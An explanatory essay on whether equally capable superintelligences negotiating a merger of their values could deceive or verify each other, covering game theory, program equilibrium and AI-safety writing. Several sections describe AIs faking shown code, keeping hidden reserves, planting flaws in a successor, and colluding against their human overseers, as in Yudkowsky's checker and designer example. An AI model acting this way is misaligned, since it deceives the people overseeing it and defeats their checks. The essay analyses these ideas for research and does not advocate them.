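# Deception and Detection Between Equally Capable Superintelligent Negotiators

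## What merging values means and what a negotiator could lie about

A values handshake is an agreement in which rival agents replace themselves with one successor that pursues a weighted mix of their goals. Writers on AI proposed it as a way for superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than people at nearly every mental task) to settle a conflict without fighting. A party's merger weight is how much its goals count in the mix. The usual proposal ties the weights to strength, so a party that would probably win a war gets the larger weight.

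Each side's weight in the merged values depends on what it wants and what it could do. Each knows these things about itself far better than its rival does, and would gain by misrepresenting them. Writers disagree about how much this matters. Some expect superintelligences to see through one another, others expect concealment to improve as fast as detection, and a few think that building the successor in full view of both sides would leave little worth lying about. No two superintelligences have negotiated, so writers draw on thought experiments, on game theory and political science developed for human conflict, and on experiments with much weaker AI systems.

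### Paperclips, thumbtacks and a 60–40 mix

The best-known account is Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). In it, humans build an AI that wants to convert the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants to convert it into thumbtacks. The two expand until they meet. Suppose the paperclip AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, the thumbtack AI has a 40 per cent chance, and both know these odds. They could then agree on the design of a child superintelligence that tries to fill the universe with paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix, and both overwrite their own programming with it.

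War looks worse than merging values. Each side risks losing everything, and even the winner will have used resources on weapons that could have gone to paperclips. Victory might also leave the winner too weak to resist a third party. A losing superintelligence might take revenge on a scale that is hard to bound. Alexander's example is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy the universe. Fighting is also unnecessary if both sides can predict who would win.

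Dividing the territory would also avoid most of these losses, but Alexander gives two reasons to merge instead. Some resources may suit paperclips and others thumbtacks, and a single owner can put each to its best use without trading. The successor would also face any third party as one force.

All this applies, in his words, to "superintelligences that trusted each other". The argument depends mostly on that condition, but he does not say how they would come to trust each other. Elsewhere in the essay he describes two players who need no trust because each holds a perfect simulation of the other's brain. He gives the paperclip and thumbtack AIs no such simulations. It would be unfair to expect a theory of verification from the essay, which appeared on April Fools' Day and uses the handshake as one of five ingredients in a half-serious argument for a godlike being made of merged superintelligences.

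### Dai's mailing-list proposal

The idea is almost ten years older than the essay. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, began with the choice two companies face when they want to cooperate: they can trade or merge. Trade brings the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts, and some deals are missed because one side knows something the other does not. A merger avoids some of these problems but adds agency costs, the permanent expense of making managers and staff serve the owners' interests. Dai suggested that AIs could merge without agency costs by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their two utility functions (a utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it) and handing over all their information and assets to it. Each original AI would have to check only once, during construction, that the new AI would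 pursue the agreed function. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

According to the same message, minds that cannot merge might each modify themselves to pursue a common function, with a trusted third party to verify the change. Groups would combine in this way until two were left, and it is unclear who would then act as the third party. Two superintelligences with no stronger power above them start in that position. They can still build a new AI together, but they have nobody to vouch for either of them.

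Within two months Dai had found cases where the weighted average fails. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), a paperclip AI and a staple AI each want at least 60 per cent of the universe turned into their own item, and anything less is worth nothing to them. A successor that maximises the weighted average cannot achieve both goals, so it pursues whichever is more likely to succeed, however small the difference. The AI with the less likely goal foresees this and refuses to merge. It would accept a nearly even chance of having its goal pursued, but a standard expected utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss between two outcomes to the better of the two.

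A second example involves differing beliefs. Two AIs find a locked safe, and each try at the combination costs a dollar. Both value the contents at 3 units and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90 per cent sure of a combination, but they favour different ones because they began with different prior probabilities. Alone, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from trying its guess, which is more than 2, so it tries. A successor with averaged beliefs gives each guess 45 per cent and expects only 1.35 units, so it leaves the safe shut. Neither AI therefore wants the merger. The terms of a handshake depend on what each party wants made, the shape of its goals, and its starting beliefs, none of which the other side can simply look up.

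Dai returned to the subject in 2019 with *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, where he judged it likely that AIs would coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can, for example by combining utility functions. He drew two consequences. First, AIs able to merge would not need law between them. This was a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who had urged people to help present-day law survive into an age of robots, because robots that kept the peace among themselves by law would respect human property under the same law. Second, an AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it could seemingly not merge with one that does not, so this safeguard might leave it at a competitive disadvantage. Both consequences assume that merging is easy, which is true only if each party can easily come to believe the other.

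### Why rational parties fight at all

Political scientists had encountered the same difficulty among states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when war always costs something, so there should always be a settlement that both sides prefer. He imagines two parties dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

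The general form also applies to merger weights. Suppose A would win a war with probability *p*, the war would cost A *a* and B *b* as fractions of the prize, and each side values the successor in proportion to its own weight in the merged values. A prefers any weight for itself above *p* − *a* to war, and B prefers any weight for A below *p* + *b*. If the paperclip AI has *p* = 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1, both sides prefer any weight for paperclips between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. The 60–40 mix is one point in that range, and the parties still have to bargain over which point to choose.

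Fearon's first explanation for war is private information, meaning facts about a party's values or strength that the other side cannot observe directly, together with a motive to misstate them. If both sides in the $100 game feel sure of victory, each expects $80 from war and no split can satisfy both. In the merger, suppose the thumbtack AI puts its own chances at 0.7 while the paperclip AI still puts its own at 0.6. The thumbtack AI now demands a weight above 0.6 and the paperclip AI a weight above 0.5, which sum to more than the total of 1. Two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so this disagreement can persist only if at least one of them knows something the other does not.

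They could close the gap by sharing what they know, but neither can simply trust what the other says. If A makes a smaller demand whenever B announces that it would fight hard, B will announce this whether or not it is true, and A learns nothing. A can learn more from a signal that a bluffer might not dare to send, such as mobilising troops, but such signals can themselves bring on the war. Fearon grants that a reputation built over many similar encounters can also make statements credible. But a values handshake happens only once, and afterwards no separate party remains to suffer for having lied.

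A negotiator may also be unable to prove its strength without weakening itself, as the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan shows. Russian leaders felt almost certain of winning and would not compromise, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew far more about its own untested army. In Fearon's account, telling the Russians its odds would not have helped because they had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. Verifiable disclosure, which means revealing a fact in a way that the other side can check and that a liar could not copy, would deal with the disbelief, but it would not help a party whose strength depends on keeping a secret from the enemy.

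Fearon's second main explanation for war is that states may be unable to make credible promises, even when neither is lying. Two gunslingers both prefer peace to a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so without a sheriff neither has reason to believe the other's promise of peace. Likewise, if striking first gives a state a large enough advantage, there may be no agreement that both sides would keep. A state that is growing stronger also cannot commit to limiting its demands later, so a declining rival may attack now, even if each understands the other's motives perfectly. Merging suits these cases well because, once the handover is complete, no separate party remains to break the promise.

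He accepts an indivisible prize as a third logically possible reason, but finds it less convincing, partly because lotteries can divide almost anything. Mafia families have apparently shared out construction contracts by lottery. Dai's 60 per cent goals also create an indivisible prize, and a coin toss before the handover could settle which goal the successor receives.

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London group that studies conflict between AI systems, have applied Fearon's scheme to artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AIs with abilities as broad as a person's. Their post *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* offers a reason for hope on each of his two main points. AGIs might let a rival inspect copies of them until it was satisfied about their commitments, and a value handshake could bind both to a treaty. The post then discusses why they might still fight. A separate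 research agenda from the center adds that the ability to make credible commitments can worsen a conflict if both sides use it to lock in incompatible demands.

Formal work has dealt mostly with promises. Game theorists showed that computer agents able to inspect one another can escape the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each party gains by betraying the other but both end up worse off if both do. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that this work assumed complete information and neglected the losses that private information causes. A dishonest negotiator would exploit private information.

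### Four claims a negotiator could fake

Before a handshake, each side has to accept four different things about the other.

1. What it values. A party gains little by naming the wrong object, since a successor built to that description would make the wrong thing. It can gain by misdescribing the shape of its goals. An AI that would be content with any number of paperclips might insist that less than 70 per cent of the universe is worth nothing to it, or that it barely minds the costs of war.

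2. How strong it is. Fearon's states have reasons to lie in either direction. They exaggerate to win concessions, and they conceal to keep the benefit of surprise.

3. That the code it shows is the code that runs, and that it holds nothing back. A party could hand over an edited copy of itself for inspection. It could also keep a hidden reserve: copies, computers or weapons that stay outside the merger.

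4. That the successor will do what the parties agreed. One of them might plant a flaw that tilts the new AI towards its own goal after the handover.

Some of these lies help hide others. If the code an AI shows an inspector is a decoy, the inspector learns nothing about the AI's values by reading it. A hidden reserve makes the estimate of a party's strength wrong. It also undoes the gain from merging, because the party would hold its share of the successor and still have an agent of its own, free to renege. Dai compared the claim about the successor with the claim about existing code. He was optimistic because all the parties would watch the successor being built, which seemed to him to make it easier to check than existing code, though he did not argue this at length.

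### The concealment–scrutiny balance

How far each of these lies could succeed depends on how well the liar can hide it and how well an inspector can find it. The detection rate is the probability that an inspection catches a given lie. It means little without the false-alarm rate, the probability that an inspection wrongly marks an honest party as lying, because an inspector who accused everyone would catch every liar. Let *d*(*n*) be the detection rate when liar and inspector both have ability *n* and the false-alarm rate is held at a fixed low level. The concealment–scrutiny balance is the value of *d*(*n*) and how it changes as *n* grows.

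Equally capable negotiators need not have even odds when one lies and the other inspects. Two equally strong chess players score about evenly over many games, but they have the same pieces and the same task, and a liar and an inspector do not. Cryptography favours the hider, because a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, while no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a practical amount of time once the numbers are long enough. If both sides get faster machines, the hider's advantage grows, because using longer numbers takes the hider little extra computation. Formal proof favours the inspector, because checking a proof line by line is routine and a sound system contains no valid proof of a false statement.

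So equal capability doesn't determine whether the detection rate rises towards certainty, falls towards zero, or settles somewhere between as both sides improve. The trend may also differ among the four claims. A successor's program might come to resemble a proof that both sides can check, while finding computers hidden in another star system requires searching a very large space. Establishing the trend requires measuring the detection rate at several levels of ability, or an argument for why deception should get easier faster than detection, or the reverse.

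## The view that superintelligences could not lie to each other

Some writers expect the detection rate for lies to approach certainty as both liar and inspector improve. They think two superintelligences could each find out what the other wants and will do, so a lie would fail and neither would try one. Their argument starts from the fact that a digital mind is a set of files.

### Minds as files

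Human negotiators know each other only through words and behaviour. Beren (2026) calls human minds autarkic, or self-sufficient, because each brain is sealed inside a body. AIs can communicate and coordinate more easily, which might let them fuse into a single "supermind", something no human organisation has done. Beren labels the essay "wildly speculative", though the contrast between brains sealed in bodies and AIs stored as files is fairly safe.

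Anyone who has a digital mind's files can copy, pause or read it, or run it on any input. Suppose the paperclip AI gives the thumbtack AI a copy of itself. The thumbtack AI can ask the copy what merger weight it would accept, then reset it and ask again with one word changed. Unlike a human prisoner under interrogation, the copy won't remember the first attempt. The thumbtack AI can also tell the copy that the merger is complete and its rival has disarmed, then watch what the copy does.

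Many weak tests can together make a strong one. If each test has a 1 per cent chance of exposing a liar, and the tests are independent, then the chance that at least one of 500 tests exposes it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. If each test also wrongly flags an honest copy once in 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one false alarm in 500 tests is about 5 per cent. But the tests may not be independent. A copy that can tell a test from a real negotiation could pass all 500, and running more tests would not help.

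A more general argument is that a hidden goal must leave traces. The goal matters to a rival only if it will one day change what the AI does. Suppose an honest AI and a liar behave identically until the day after the handover, when they receive the same inputs but act differently. Two computers that respond differently to the same inputs must differ in their programs or stored data, so the liar's files must already contain the difference, unless something outside them supplies it later. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, is sceptical of much of the case for transparency, but she too expects an intention to deceive to leave some causal traces. An inspector might look for them in an agent's history and in slight inconsistencies of behaviour. However, an equally capable inspector may be unable to find them in any reasonable time.

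### Rewriting goals to win trust

This view does not require minds to be easy to read from the start. An agent that others can check will get offers that an unreadable agent will not, so an unreadable agent has a reason to make itself legible, meaning that others can check what it will do. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the fullest account of this incentive. The orthogonality thesis, due to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Miller and his co-authors object that a clever enough AGI may see reasons to change its goals.

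A superintelligence would not normally change its goal. A paperclip maximiser that considers switching to thumbtacks judges the switch by how many paperclips would result, so it keeps its goal. Miller and colleagues set out three conditions under which an agent would probably change its goal: it expects to do better by its old goal if it adopts a new one, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can observe its goals at least in part.

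Miller and colleagues give the example of a game between an AGI and a person called Alice, who can be nice or mean. The AGI promises her a reward for being nice, but once she has been nice, giving her the reward no longer serves its interests. Alice foresees this and is mean, which leaves both worse off than if the AGI had been able to bind itself. If the AGI visibly rewrites its goals so that breaking its word would be very bad for it, Alice can believe the promise. Others can also learn something from an agent's refusal to do this. Miller and colleagues compare it to a spell that anyone could cast on themselves before a negotiation or a criminal trial, and that everyone would know forced them to tell the truth. Once such a spell existed, people would distrust anyone who did not cast it.

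An AGI could show others its code, perhaps after rewriting it to make its goals easier to find. A group of AGIs that wanted to keep other details secret could submit their code to a program that reveals only each one's utility function. An AGI's actions can also reveal its goals. It could act against its own interests to mislead observers, but each such act would set back its goals, and an AGI spread over light-years would have trouble keeping up a consistent pretence. Miller and colleagues therefore expect many kinds of AGI to seek credible ways of changing their goals, and perhaps to converge on goals that others can easily verify in code.

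The same paper gives several reasons for doubt. Changing its goals leaves an AGI worse off by the standard of its old goals, so it would do better to fake the change. It might also change sincerely but hide a virus near its code that later restores the old goals. The changed AGI would not want its old goals restored and would spend resources searching itself for such a virus, and its partners would worry about one too. Each of these worries lowers the value of the change as a signal.

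The ability to lie can also be worth keeping even when everyone knows about it. In another of the paper's examples, an AGI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, destroys it if it knows the castle is weak, and raids the surrounding fields if it is unsure. An AGI that cannot lie will say when its castle is strong, so the attacker can infer weakness from its silence, and it loses the castle half the time. An AGI that can lie cannot convince the attacker that its castle is strong or weak, so it always suffers the raid. If losing the castle is a loss of 100 and a raid is a loss of 20, the AGI that cannot lie has an expected loss of 50, compared with 20 for the AGI that can.

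Self-modification also raises a problem that better inspection would not solve. Suppose two agents must divide $100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. One could rewrite itself so that it truly hated any share below $80, and the other would probably give way, though if both did this, both would get nothing. A paperclip AI that was happy with any number of paperclips could do the same before a merger. Instead of pretending that a weight below 70 per cent in the merged AI's goals was worthless to it, it could make this true. An inspector who read its code would correctly report that the AI was honest.

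### Programs that read each other

Game theory gives a precise account of what agents gain when they can read each other. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considered players who each hand a program to a shared computer, which runs them all. He drew on John von Neumann's idea that a program is a set of instructions and also a file, which other programs can read and compare with their own text. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma, played once, with these payoffs to player 1:

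| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 5 | 1 |

Player 2 faces the same payoffs in reverse. If the players choose moves directly, each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and each gets 1. Suppose instead that both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3.

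If player 1 switches to a different program while player 2 keeps the original, player 2's program finds that the texts differ and defects. Player 1 then gets 1 if its new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, both less than the 3 it gave up. The same is true for player 2, so neither gains by switching alone. Tennenholtz calls such a set of programs a program equilibrium. His proof depends only on the order of the payoffs, because a deviator gets at most the payoff for mutual defection, which is lower than the payoff for mutual cooperation. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so the ability to read code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

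Tennenholtz extended the result to games with any number of players. Each player has a threat point, the most it can secure when all the others try to hold it down. Programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives every player at least its threat point, because each program plays its agreed part if all the programs' texts match and punishes any player whose text differs. If war is the worst that the paperclip and thumbtack AIs can do to each other, their threat points are what each expects from war, 0.5 and 0.3. Programs could then hold them to any weight in the range that both prefer to war.

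Tennenholtz's equilibrium requires the two programs to have identical text. An extra blank line in one would make both defect, and the programs of AIs built in separate galaxies would never match by chance. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, called the equilibrium fragile and unlikely to occur in practice. In later designs, each program checks what the other will do, regardless of its text.

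Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used formal proof. Their FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other even if their text differs. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both FairBots cooperate". If it is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will cooperate, which makes the statement true. The formal system can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement, and both FairBots find the proof and cooperate. As long as the system proves only true statements, a FairBot never cooperates with a program that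 defects against it.

Oesterheld's program uses simulation. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise runs the other program to see how it would respond, then copies that move. The 5 per cent chance keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. The chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average, always in cooperation, and each program copies that move back up the chain. A program that always defects gains little against it, with an expected payoff of 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, well below the 3 it could have had by cooperating. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, a 2025 paper, extends the method to a much wider range of outcomes, but also proves that simulation cannot sustain everything Tennenholtz's theorem allows unless the programs can read the same random numbers.

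All these results assume that each party can see the other's true source code. Tennenholtz's shared computer runs the same texts that the players submit, so nobody can show one program and run another. He also used a simple programming language without loops, so every program was certain to stop. Two rival superintelligences have no such shared computer, and the theorem does not show that they could see each other's true code. An observer has to infer what code a machine is running, for instance from a dump of its memory, as an answer to the forum question *How could AIs see each other's source code* points out, and a rival might supply a fake copy.

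The programs also do not reveal the players' goals. When two identical programs meet, each player knows how the other will act, but it may still have been deceived about the other's goals while they bargained over which program to submit.

### Coordinating on probable code

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also co-wrote the paper on FairBots, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, that people cannot stay safe by playing AIs off against each other. In his view, sufficiently advanced AIs could coordinate without knowing each other's exact source code. Each would need only a probability distribution over the programs the other might be running, and could work out what most of those programs would do. He concludes that any system of sufficiently intelligent agents "can probably behave as a single agent".

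In his example, people ask one AI to check designs for molecular machines that another AI produces. Secretly, the checker wants paperclips and the designer wants staples. The designer may not be able to work out what the checker wants, but it can commit to sharing half the universe with any agent that lets its designs through. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in the design, and that superintelligence will visibly divide the universe between the two AIs.

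He writes that the first version works if the checker can verify the designer's commitment, which is the point in dispute. The second needs the checker to read a mind that the designer wrote for the purpose, and a designer who wants its code understood will make it easier to read than a liar would. Both AIs also face an unusually easy bargain, since half the universe is far more than their human operators meant to give either one. Two equal rivals haggling over whether paperclips should get 55 or 65 per cent have much less room for error about each other.

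Elsewhere in the list, Yudkowsky warns that a strategically aware AI can choose its visible outputs to deceive, so watching its behaviour is not a reliable way to learn what it wants to hide. He had human inspectors in mind, and he thinks superintelligences would be better than people at reasoning about code. But he doesn't explain why greater intelligence should help the inspector more than the deceiver. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, the online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeats the conclusion that AIs would have "no trouble colluding" against humans.

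Bostrom is more cautious about agreements between superintelligences. His book *Superintelligence* has a chapter on worlds in which several of them compete. According to a summary of the chapter, Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), a treaty could help them avoid wars and arms races, settle space at the best pace for everyone, and vet new kinds of machine intelligence before using them, but ensuring compliance would be hard, as it is with any international agreement. Bostrom's earlier paper on worlds under a single highest decision-maker, *What is a Singleton?*, considers a shared code of conduct that might spread until everyone followed it, if monitoring and enforcement were feasible enough. Both passages leave open whether superintelligences could check on each other.

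### Compact minds and trained minds

Confidence that superintelligences could check each other comes in good part from an early picture of AI. In a post written at the Center on Long-Term Risk, Leskelä says that early discussions of AI safety often assumed advanced AI would come from an understanding of the basic principles of intelligence. Such a mind might be elegant and compact, with its goals written down as a utility function, and perhaps fully transparent to any other mind of similar ability. "Checking each other's source code" became shorthand for this kind of mutual understanding. Two such minds could merge their goals by combining their utility functions.

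Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, describes the same ideal, in which AGIs read each other's code, negotiate and adopt a shared utility function. Bayesian Investor doubts that it will work quite like this, because an explicit utility function probably won't capture all of an AGI's values and other AGIs may be unsure whether that AGI is deceiving them about its code.

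Leskelä replies to the early picture by arguing that developers now gain capability mostly by training systems in ever larger and more complex environments, and much less by working out how thought is put together. If that continues, superhuman AIs may be as messy and opaque as human brains, and may understand each other no better than people do. They might even do worse, because people share an evolutionary history and have strong adaptations for social life, while two AIs trained separately by different methods may have very little in common. If so, the detection rate depends on the similarity of liar and inspector as well as their capability. Two copies of one system might read each other well, but the paperclip and thumbtack AIs, built by different species in different galaxies, would be about the least able of any pair to do so.

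A large advantage in ability may not help much in reading another mind. No person can look at a snapshot of a salamander's brain and predict the animal's next move. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, millions of times fewer than a person. Researchers have spent years trying to reproduce its behaviour from the wiring and still do not understand most of it. The comparison is imperfect, since people did not evolve to read neurons and a superintelligence could build tools for the job, but it counts against the assumption that a mind can read anything simpler than itself.

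*Joey Marcellino's Shortform* raised the problem for program equilibrium. A superintelligence's source code is likely to be a neural network, and proving things about a neural network may take more computation than anyone has. Someone replied that the problem might not apply to superintelligences that appear late in a period of rapid self-improvement, since they could have moved on to other designs.

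Leskelä thinks superhuman systems might come to understand the foundations of intelligence better than people do and rebuild themselves in a form that others can read, particularly if being trusted brought them enough trade. In that case, she would expect early AIs to be poor at making credible commitments, despite superhuman ability in other things, and their successors to be good at it. Some researchers think that readable designs perform almost as well as others, at least on narrow tasks such as prediction, because many different models can do the same task well and some of them are likely to be understandable. Leskelä doubts that this holds for general intelligence under competition, where an AI that gave up some efficiency to be readable could fall behind one that did not.

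Rebuilding would also allow a kind of deception that no inspection of the finished mind could rule out. Before making itself transparent, the AI could have changed something in its surroundings, for example by setting up a machine to act on its old goals later. The inspector would find an honest mind but would still have to search everywhere that mind had been able to reach.

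## The view that hiding improves as fast as looking

Some writers argue that superintelligence would make negotiators better at lying as well as at inspecting each other, so they expect the detection rate to stay flat or even fall as both sides improve. Much of their case appears in the comments under *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a 2017 post on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI.

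The post's author had noticed that two problems are alike. An AI that cooperates with a rival must judge whether the rival's actions will serve its own goals, and an AI that rewrites itself must judge the same about its successor. Both are hard because no agent can fully understand another that is as powerful and complex as itself. Researchers call the difficulty in the second case the Löbian obstacle. A consistent formal system cannot prove its own soundness, so an AI that insists on such a proof can approve only a successor that reasons in a weaker system, and that successor can approve only one weaker still. The obstacle may not be absolute, since a related post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, describes a program that can accept an exact copy of itself as its successor.

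A commenter replied that a rival's goal is harder to verify than a successor's. An AI that builds a successor knows what goal it gave it. But a rival that states its goal and sends its source code as evidence gives no reason to believe it, because it could have faked the code. The commenter added that the more advanced both agents are, the harder it is for them to prove their values to each other, and recalled having once concluded, "too strongly", that any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war.

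The commenter was probably Alexey Turchin, a writer on global catastrophic risks. *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, by Turchin and Denkenberger, raises the same objection to exchanging source code. It also defines militarisation much as the commenter defines war, in terms of changing an opponent's will without negotiation. The comment claims that superintelligences could not verify each other's values and would therefore fight, but the second claim does not automatically follow from the first.

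### Why a liar might keep pace

Another participant in the thread trusted superintelligences to find a way to prove things to each other. The commenter answered that an AI able to prove its rationality could also fake the proof. An inspector has to accept some kind of evidence, such as a file, a test result or a reading from a machine's memory. A liar as clever as the inspector can work out what evidence would satisfy it and produce that. If the inspector raises its standards, the liar can work out the new ones too.

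A liar who knows the standard of evidence can't always meet it, since no one can write a valid proof of a false theorem. The argument that hiding improves as fast as looking is stronger for claims about the physical world, because a rival could supply a valid proof about a program it isn't running.

The liar also moves first and can prepare for centuries before the two sides meet. It needs only one hiding place, while the inspector has to consider all of them. The commenter drew on experience in business, where almost every deal had included some cheating, of a new kind each time, and therefore saw a deal with no visible cheating as a bad sign.

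A rough calculation shows how this could lower the detection rate as both sides grow. Suppose a mind has 100 parts, and a hidden goal takes effect only through one combination of three. There are 161,700 combinations, so an inspector that can check 16,170 of them has a 10 per cent chance of finding the right one. If the size of the mind and the number of checks both double, there are about 1.3 million combinations, the inspector can check 32,340, and its chance falls to about 2.5 per cent. If the goal depended on a single part, doubling both would leave the chance unchanged.

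Real inspectors would not search blindly, and any trace of the hidden goal would narrow the search. The liar's head start is also a drawback, because the liar must choose a hiding place that survives every test before it knows how its rival will look.

If the two AIs have equal computing power, the inspector also cannot run a full copy of its rival at full speed and do anything else at the same time. With half its power, it could run the copy at half speed, and would need two years to watch one year of behaviour. A goal that the rival means to act on thousands of years after the handover would never show up. The inspector could try to convince the copy that the handover was long past, but it would have to forge a world well enough to deceive a mind as able as its own. If forgery is as easy as the sceptics say, though, the inspector could do this.

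An inspector may not need to simulate everything about its rival, because it only needs to know what the rival wants. Similarly, an engineer can certify that a bridge will carry a lorry without predicting how every bolt will vibrate. It is unclear whether a large mind's goals can be checked separately from the rest of it. Leskelä suggests that if AIs remained too messy for each other to interpret, they might build an arbitrator with vastly more computing power than any of them to judge whether their commitments were sincere. She doubts that this would always be worthwhile, because nobody knows how much more capable the arbitrator would have to be, and running it could take more resources than the extra deals were worth.

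Finally, the inspector may have much more to lose from missing a lie than the liar has from being caught. Suppose, as before, that the paperclip AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war in which each side would lose 0.1 of the prize. The two sides agree on a 60–40 merger, but the thumbtack AI keeps a hidden reserve. If the paperclip AI misses the reserve, it could lose its entire 0.6 share. If it finds the reserve, it would still rather make a deal than fight, so it can only bargain the thumbtack AI down from 0.4 to 0.3, which is what war is worth to the thumbtack AI.

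A party that expects to deal with others again has more to lose from being caught in a deception. But Leskelä points out that reputation is weak assurance when the stakes keep rising. Whatever they mean to do later, most agents would prefer to be honest while little is at stake, and they can expect fewer future dealings once one side is able to wipe out the others. Decades of fair trade between the paperclip and thumbtack AIs would be weak evidence of how either would behave during a merger.

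### Blind spots and prepared surroundings

These arguments treat the two sides as equal in every respect. Two AIs could be equal overall and still have very different strengths, because they have worked in different domains, have different histories and want different things. Leskelä calls the resulting gaps local blind spots, and thinks they might let an agent conceal its intentions in practice, even from an equally capable rival. For example, an AI that had long mined asteroids might know ways of burying machinery that its rival had never had reason to study.

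But the liar has blind spots too. The asteroid miner might leave a trace in its trade records that it would never think to remove but a rival with long experience of markets would notice at once. Leskelä also sees a use for such differences when there are many agents, because one may spot a detail that another missed. Agents with different specialities could sell each other inspections. If A trusts B and B trusts C, A and C could use B to check their agreements with each other. Two superintelligences with no third party cannot do this, so luck largely determines which of them benefits from a blind spot.

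Leskelä's definition of commitment ability also does not rule out an agent that tampers with its surroundings before an inspection. She defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to give others the same picture of its future behaviour as it has itself. She concedes that an agent could do this while withholding something it knows about the world, such as a process it started earlier. Requiring the agent to hide nothing relevant would close this gap, but she thinks that would be impossibly strict, because even tiny differences in belief between two agents might matter.

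The same problem affects simple commitment devices. An agent whose mind is hard to read might instead build a machine that responds in an obvious way, as the Soviet Union presumably did during the Cold War with systems that could launch a nuclear retaliation on sensor readings alone. An inspector could understand such a machine completely, but the agent would still control the machine's surroundings and might arrange them so that the machine never triggered. The inspector would again have to search the surroundings, a task that grows with the territory the agent has occupied.

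### Researchers who are unsure

A reader of *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Jesse Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) asked how an AGI that inspected a copy of its rival would know the copy was accurate. One of the authors agreed that the case for optimism can be overstated if it skips such practical problems, and knew of no paper on programs that read each other's code that explained how an agent could get enough evidence that the code was real.

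The post had assumed that AGIs might solve these problems in ways that people cannot foresee. The author still found this plausible, but thought that AGIs might equally find unforeseen ways to deceive each other, and did not know how the balance would shift as agents became smarter. This weakens the optimistic case, because the argument that superintelligences will find a way applies to deception as much as to detection.

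This view also counts against the sceptics' stronger claim that proving one's values gets harder as agents advance. If a liar only keeps up with an inspector, the detection rate stays constant. For the rate to fall, the liar must gain more from each improvement than the inspector does, as in the example with three parts, and the commenter did not argue that it does. Leskelä also leaves open how the effort of careful concealment compares with the effort of detecting it from an agent's behaviour and history.

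### From distrust to war

The commenter thought that destroying an agent that might be cheating would be unfortunate but best. Another participant replied that war wastes resources, and that rational agents fight only if they disagree about who would win, which means at least one of them is wrong. Sufficiently rational agents would agree on the likely outcome and divide the resources accordingly. Others in the thread raised Fearon's point about private information, and one of them proposed testing the question with a simple game in which only one side knows what it would lose by fighting.

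Nobody in the thread solved the game, but a simplified version can be solved by hand. The paperclip AI's odds and costs are as before, so war is worth 0.5 to it. The paperclip AI demands a merger weight, and the thumbtack AI must accept or fight. The thumbtack AI's cost of war is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25, and only it knows which. If the cost is low, war is worth 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35 to it, so it accepts any demand up to 0.65. If the cost is high, it accepts any demand up to 0.85.

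If the paperclip AI demands 0.65, it avoids war for certain. If it demands 0.85, it gets 0.85 half the time and a war worth 0.5 to it the other half, an average of 0.675. That is slightly better, so it demands 0.85 and accepts an even chance of war. If the thumbtack AI could prove its cost of war, the paperclip AI would demand the most the thumbtack AI would accept, and there would be no war. If the thumbtack AI could forge the proof, it would always claim a low cost, and the paperclip AI would learn nothing.

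So rational agents may sometimes fight because they cannot verify each other's claims, but they can also avoid war without verifying them. If the paperclip AI thought the low cost was more than about 57 per cent likely, it would make the safe demand every time, and there would be no war even though it still could not check anything the thumbtack AI told it.

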